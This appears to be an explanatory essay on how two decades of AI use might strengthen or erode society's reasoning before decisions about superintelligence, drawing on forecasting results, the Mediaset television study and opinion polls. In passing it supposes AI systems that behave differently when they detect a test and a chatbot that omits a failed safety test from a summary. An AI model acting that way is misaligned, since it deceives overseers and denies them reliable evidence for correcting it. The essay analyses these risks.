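Some scoring rules make honesty the best strategy for forecasters. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50%, and 0.30 for saying 100%.

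By the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasters had almost caught up with professionals. The forecasting site Metaculus compares ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they now trailed by 0.26, which could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute also found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier had thought that AI couldn't compete with the best humans.

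Adding more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points, presumably because the weaker bots lowered its score and many of them made the same mistakes.

These results show that AI can learn to make good judgments about politics even when no program can mark its answers right away. But most of these questions are settled within months, so developers can learn from thousands of scored forecasts. Decisions about superintelligence depend on rare events that may be years away. Suppose one adviser puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 5%. The chance of twenty years without a catastrophe is 82% if the first is right and 36% if the second is. After twenty such years, someone who trusted both equally at the start should be only 70% sure that the first was right.

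Forethought acknowledges that past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions, and that models often fail to detect when they are dealing with unfamiliar cases. It expects even less feedback on another of its designs, which would run hundreds of simulated futures to show where a policy might lead, because nobody can check a scenario for 2030 until that year. An AI "game master" would also decide what happens in every simulation, so three hundred runs that end well could all reflect the same mistaken assumption.

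### Getting feedback sooner

People can judge forecasters on questions that will be settled soon. A legislator could give more weight to an adviser who had correctly predicted how often monitors would catch malicious code in the next generation of models. But skill at predicting next year's models may not carry over to a system that behaves differently when it detects a test. Forethought suggests testing forecasting methods on the past, using models trained only on text from before a certain date. If a model trained on nothing written after 2000 could forecast 2020 well, it would have shown some long-range skill without anyone waiting twenty years. This method still couldn't test forecasts about superintelligence directly, because there are no past examples of it.

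AI tools can also split an argument into steps and check each one. Suppose a company's safety case has ten steps, all of which must hold. Nine are factual, such as whether the tests took place and the figures are right, and checking makes each 99% certain. The tenth is that the model will behave after release as it did in the tests, which experts consider 60% likely. If the steps are independent, the whole argument is about 55% likely to hold, and further checking of the first nine can't raise that above 60%. Splitting the argument lets people see that the debate should be about the tenth step.

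Much of the work doesn't need wisdom. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter argues that AI helps mainly by doing large amounts of clerical work, such as tracing sources, finding the best arguments on each side and recording which claims depend on which evidence. Even if Dai is right about philosophy, AI could still show a legislator that a cited study doesn't support a company's claim. This is the best answer to the doubt, although people would still have to make the final judgment, and they may be out of practice.

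Users also need to know that nobody has slanted the tools. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* suggests an independent organisation to evaluate how truthful popular AI systems are. If it published its methods, critics could rerun its tests and find mistakes. But a charity that builds its checker on an AI company's model could inherit the model's bias in favour of that company, and publishing the checker's own code wouldn't reveal it. The charity could compare results from several models, including ones that anyone can download and inspect, and have people recheck a random sample. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that rapid, largely automated progress on these tools would bring its own risks. One obvious risk is that people would have less time for such checks.

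Forethought worries that if forecasts keep improving with more computing power, the richest users could outmanoeuvre everyone else. An AI company that spent a thousand times as much as a regulator on forecasting might foresee the consequences of a proposed rule long before the regulator did.

### Who would check?

Forethought expects most people won't care enough to seek out tools like these. Most people who get news from chatbots don't regularly click through to the source, even though it takes only a moment. The reader who praised clerical checking also thinks lack of motivation may be most of the problem. People who feel threatened, or who can't tell what is true, fall back on loyalty to their group. Convincing fakes can therefore do harm even if nobody believes them, because they make people give up on finding out what is true.

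However, people tend to judge their opponents' arguments more strictly than their own, so even those who care little about the truth may check the other side's claims. If supporters and opponents of an AI bill each ran the other side's claims through a checker, they would catch many false ones. But this works only if the audience trusts the results. Forethought expects people with poor records to attack the ratings and perhaps build rival tools that rate them more favorably. A selection rule like the one in Community Notes could help, since neither side could easily dismiss a correction that its own members had found helpful.

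People can benefit from these tools without using them. Hardly anyone looks at data from weather satellites, but many people get better forecasts because of it. Forethought therefore suggests building checks into web browsers and social networks, or designing tools for experts and organisations. It expects governments and companies to be the main users of forecasting tools.

However, Forethought points out that a person or group inside an organisation has to stake their reputation on a new tool, and an aide whose boss has already promised to vote for an AI bill has little reason to run one that might find fault with the bill. A legislature could avoid relying on the aide by automatically checking every AI company's safety report and publishing the results before hearings. Legislators would be more likely to read the results if they expected their opponents to quote them.

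## What twenty years would change

By the 2040s, people would have used AI advisers, and perhaps tools for checking them, for two decades. They might reason about superintelligence better than people new to AI, because they would know its faults. They might also reason worse, if small losses had compounded over that time.

### How losses could compound

Yang and colleagues expect persuasion, cognitive offloading and narrowing feedback loops to amplify one another. A voter who has relied on a chatbot to read every AI bill since 2030 knows little that would help them recognize a false argument. If a chatbot persuades thousands of such voters that outside safety tests are pointless, those voters will repeat the claim online, and developers will train the next model on their posts. Some evidence supports each step, but nobody has measured the whole process. If each step passes on only a small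 part of the effect, the effect will die out instead of growing.

Forethought gives a more general reason to expect compounding. People use their present judgment to choose the tools they will reason with next. For example, legislative staff who can still find errors in a briefing will replace a checking tool that misses them, but staff who can't may keep whichever tool they trusted first. Forethought compares this to cults, which often cut members off from the friends and relatives who might change their minds.

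Some invented numbers show why the starting direction matters. Suppose a society's reasoning is one point below the level at which it would hold steady, and the shortfall grows by 20% a year. The shortfall will be 6 points after ten years and 38 after twenty, with more than half of the increase in the last five years. A society that started one point above that level would end up 38 points above it if its lead grew at the same rate. But if people also correct a quarter of the shortfall each year, it shrinks by 5% a year, and only about a third of a point is left after twenty years.

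Forethought describes two kinds of correction that have worked in the past. First, distorting public debate takes effort and willing helpers, and worse distortion provokes more opposition. Second, people stop trusting bad sources and find new ways to check claims. AI could weaken the first by doing the helpers' work, and the second by changing public debate faster than people can adapt. The distortion would still have limits, because people aren't infinitely suggestible and can compare what they hear with events or with what people say in other countries.

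If superintelligence takes until the 2040s because somebody has slowed AI down, people will have more time to adapt to each generation of models than they would in a fast race.

### What people learn from living with AI

In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. The other side's lawyers had looked for the cases and couldn't find them. As news of the affair spread, some judges began to require lawyers to disclose their use of AI.

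The courts adapted quickly, but the opposing side had a reason to check citations and could compare them with a record of real cases that didn't come from ChatGPT. If a chatbot leaves a failed safety test out of a summary, readers have no false citation to look up. Twenty years of experience would probably teach people more about invented facts than about omissions. Some of what they learned would also go out of date, because each new model has different faults.

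Accidents would also provide evidence. Suppose that by 2045 companies had declared 400 advanced models safe and 30 of them had later caused serious incidents. A legislator could then start from a failure rate of 7.5%. That would be a better starting point than any available in 2026, although a superintelligent system might fail more often or less visibly.

Learning may be harder for institutions than for individuals. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) warns that AI could make institutions worse at hearing and responding to the public. If a regulator asked for comments on a licensing rule and received two million, most of them written by AI, officials would struggle to tell what people wanted. They would probably also need an AI system to summarise the comments.

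### Whether the overall effect is good

Optimists think AI will harm reasoning in some ways but probably improve it overall. It can check facts and arguments with little effort, and discuss a hard question for as long as anyone likes. AI systems can earn trust on questions with known answers, and that trust might carry over to open questions. Competition should also help if customers prefer honest models and companies have to supply them.

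Pessimists reply that superintelligence could cause an "epistemic collapse", in which people no longer share any way of deciding what is true. Community Notes works because people who disagree about facts still mostly agree on what counts as evidence. They might stop agreeing on that if new discoveries kept overturning their basic beliefs. People might also not have the years it takes to build track records.

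Twenty years of preparation would answer part of this reply. By 2045 there could be long track records, if people had kept them. But they would be records of ordinary AI, and the pace of discovery could jump once a superintelligent system was running. The pessimists' argument therefore applies mainly after release, which makes it more important to reason well about whether to release the system.

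The optimists' argument from competition is weaker, because customers can't reward honesty they can't detect. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people couldn't detect honesty without feedback. The Claude users studied by Sharma and colleagues gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked disempowering them.

### Three extra years of Italian television

Nobody has observed twenty years of chatbot use, so the nearest evidence comes from older media. The Italian businessman Silvio Berlusconi built a commercial television network, Mediaset, in the early 1980s and first ran for office in 1994. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) studied whether people with early access to Mediaset later voted differently.

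In 1985 about half of Italians could receive Mediaset well, and by the end of 1990 98% could. Until 1991 it broadcast no news, only entertainment such as soap operas, cartoons and quiz shows. Its early transmitters came from local stations, and hills blocked the signal in some towns but not in others nearby. The researchers calculated the signal strength in each of Italy's 8,100 municipalities from the positions of all 1,710 transmitters. They then compared towns within the same small area, allowing for the signal each would have received without hills in the way. The remaining differences were largely due to chance and unrelated to how the towns had voted before Berlusconi entered politics.

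Towns that received Mediaset television before 1985 had it about three years longer, on average, than towns that received it later. In their 2017 working paper, Durante and colleagues estimate that a signal one standard deviation stronger in 1985 raised the vote for Berlusconi's party by 0.85 percentage points in 1994. The effect lasted five elections and was 1.02 points in 2008. By 2013 it had faded, but the same towns gave 0.52 points more to the Five Star Movement, a new party led by a former comedian. The American Economic Association's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019) notes that Mediaset's viewers didn't seem to have become more conservative. The two parties disagreed on most policies, but both used simple language and attacked the political establishment.

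Almost all of the effect came from people who had been under 10 or at least 55 in 1985, the age groups that watched the most television. The older group had become attached to the network. Once the network introduced news programmes, which favoured Berlusconi, a stronger early signal made this group 17 percentage points more likely to watch them.

A stronger early signal lowered the children's numeracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation on an international test they took as adults, about 27 years later. That is enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 40th. Their literacy was about a fifth of a standard deviation lower, though the evidence for that is weaker. They were also less interested in politics.

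The most relevant finding for AI is that a few years' difference in childhood exposure could still matter decades later, even though nobody had intended that effect. Berlusconi said he had no plans to enter politics until 1992 or 1993. An AI company could likewise change how a generation reasons without trying to.

The comparison between television and AI is looser in other ways. Voting for a populist party isn't an error of reasoning, and a numeracy test measures individual skill, not how well a society corrects its mistakes. Television may have harmed children by taking time from reading, whereas a chatbot can do a child's homework or explain it. Durante and colleagues cite evidence that educational television improved children's skills, so what children do with AI may matter more than how long they use it.

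This study was possible only because some towns got Mediaset years after others. Chatbots reached most of the world's internet users within a few years, so historians in 2050 will have little chance to compare towns that got them early with towns that got them late.

### Printing and comic books

The best example of successful adaptation is the adaptation to printing, which took about two centuries. Printing helped make possible the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment, which Forethought cites as periods when good reasoning reinforced itself. Johannes Gutenberg printed his Bible in about 1455. In the 1480s printers began to sell the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for prosecuting witches, which went through many editions. The Royal Society, whose motto means "take nobody's word for it", was founded in London in 1660, and its journal followed in 1665. Scholars could then read about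 one another's experiments, repeat them and publish the errors they found.

Europeans took about two centuries to build some of the institutions that made printing useful for correcting mistakes. Modern societies should adapt to AI faster because they already have scientific journals, courts and a free press. But AI is also changing how those institutions work, so they can't simply apply their old methods to it.

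People have also often been wrong about the harm a new medium would do. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told a US Senate subcommittee that comic books contributed to juvenile delinquency, and publishers soon adopted a strict content code. Decades later the researcher Carol Tilley found from Wertham's files that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence.

Such mistakes are a good reason to want measurements before accepting a new alarm, including the one about AI, but they don't show that the alarm is false. The Italian evidence suggests that people who worried about television were partly right, although they would have been wrong to condemn educational programmes too.

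### More use and more worry

In the United States, concern about AI hasn't fallen as people have used it more, as it should have if using AI lulled them into trusting it. The table, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), shows the percentage of adults who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
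|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 52 | 52 |

Other polls in 2026 found similar worries. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% doubted that companies would develop AI responsibly.

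Concern among all adults jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since, while chatbot use has grown greatly. Concern kept rising among people under 30, most of whom use chatbots. They may be learning about AI's faults from experience, but worry about jobs is another likely reason, since 73% of them expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024. The surveys also don't follow the same people over time, and someone who was 27 in 2021 had left the under-30 group by 2026.

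People can worry about AI without being good at judging what it tells them. A voter may distrust every AI company and still accept a chatbot's summary of a bill, because reading the bill would take all evening.

### Reversing a decline, and noticing it

A decline in a society's collective epistemic capacity is reversible if the society can rebuild that capacity before it needs it. He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* that early intervention may be able to reverse dangerous effects of AI's hidden influence on ideas. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* describes a future in which people defer more and more to AI systems until the habit sustains itself. Neither account gives a point after which it would be too late to reverse the decline.

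Some losses would surely take longer to reverse than others. A legislature could restore hearings within a year, and an unread archive would still be there for anyone who becomes curious. Skills take longer to rebuild, especially if the people who could teach them have retired. Suppose a country needs 12 years to train new people who can check AI systems unaided. If it notices the shortage in 2030, they will be ready by 2042, but if it notices in 2040, they won't be ready until 2052, possibly years after the decision about superintelligence. Yang and colleagues urge people to act before the capacity to respond has eroded, because repairing the damage requires that capacity.

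Societies would need to reason well to notice that their reasoning had got worse. A parliamentary committee in 2045 might ask an AI system to compare recent speeches about AI with those from the 2020s, to find out whether public debate has got worse. The system might rate the recent speeches higher because they are clearer and better organised, but they may be clearer because the same system drafted them. Committee members who have always relied on AI for this work would have no other standard. The few who remember the 2020s might sound merely nostalgic, and they might be, since people often believe that public debate used to be better.

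A slow decline is hard to see even with good data. Suppose the share of people who can find a planted error in an AI summary falls by one percentage point a year. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so the drop from one year to the next would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. The total fall of 20 points would be obvious, but only if someone had given the same test throughout.

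Hardly anyone is running such a test. Liu and colleagues point out that there is little evidence on how gradual, "boiling frog" harms from AI would develop, and Freire and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time. Marchal and colleagues add that the loss of skills may take years to appear, while AI changes so fast that a long study may describe systems nobody uses any more. They also say that how to measure the health of a society's reasoning is an open problem.

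### Ways to keep an independent check

A government or a group of universities could run its own AI model and publish its training data and instructions. The operator would have no product to sell, and outsiders could examine the model's internal activity for undisclosed positions. But the model would be trained on much of the same internet data as commercial models, so it would share many of their errors, and the government might put pressure on the operator. Keeping up with the leading companies would be very expensive, and few people might choose a weaker model. Italy's state broadcaster, RAI, was a public alternative to the commercial broadcaster Mediaset and showed mostly news, educational programmes and political discussion, but by 1987 Mediaset's audience was about as large as RAI's. Even an unpopular public model could be useful if officials routinely compared its answers with those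 of commercial models.

Marchal and colleagues propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have vetted. Libraries, universities and cultural organisations would maintain them. If an AI system's answer in 2045 contradicted such a collection, someone would have a reason to investigate. The main danger is that a collection preserves old mistakes. One from 1980 would have blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, so the curators would need a way to correct entries and keep a public record of the changes. They would also have to vet entries without relying on the AI systems the collection is supposed to check.

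A collection can't replace a person who questions witnesses, so Marchal and colleagues also want public and private money to support human experts, including librarians, editors and journalists. These people need real work to stay in practice, which means paying for some work twice. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 AI safety reports a year and has people recheck 50 of them, chosen at random, without AI. If its AI system misses a serious fault in one report in 50 and the human checkers always find it, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one such fault in a year and a 99% chance within five years. These checks are cheap and will expose a persistent weakness, but they don't protect against a single fatal mistake in one of the other 950 reports, so people would have to recheck everything for a decision about superintelligence.

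Designers can also leave more of the thinking to users. Enríquez and colleagues recommend making AI help optional and deliberately adding some friction. For instance, software could ask legislators to write down their own view of a bill before it shows them the AI's. This takes time, and users may dislike it. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that people may find an assistant pedantic if it keeps raising other perspectives, and a company that built one might lose customers to a competitor with a more agreeable assistant. A legislature can avoid that problem by imposing the friction only on its own staff.

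Regularly testing whether people can find planted errors would show whether any of this was working. A country could test random samples of adults and of legislative staff, and let only half of each sample use AI. About 1,500 unaided people in each round would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55% in the share who find a given error. A test of this size is feasible, since the international skills test that revealed the effect of Italian television included 4,598 people in Italy alone.

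The organisers would have to keep some questions secret for twenty years, have people mark the answers, and pay participants enough to make an effort. If the unaided group got worse while the group with AI got better, the country would be turning into Onewell. It might accept that for most purposes and train a small group of independent checkers. But it could make that choice knowingly only if it had started testing in the 2020s, when there were still many adults who had learned to read a report without AI.
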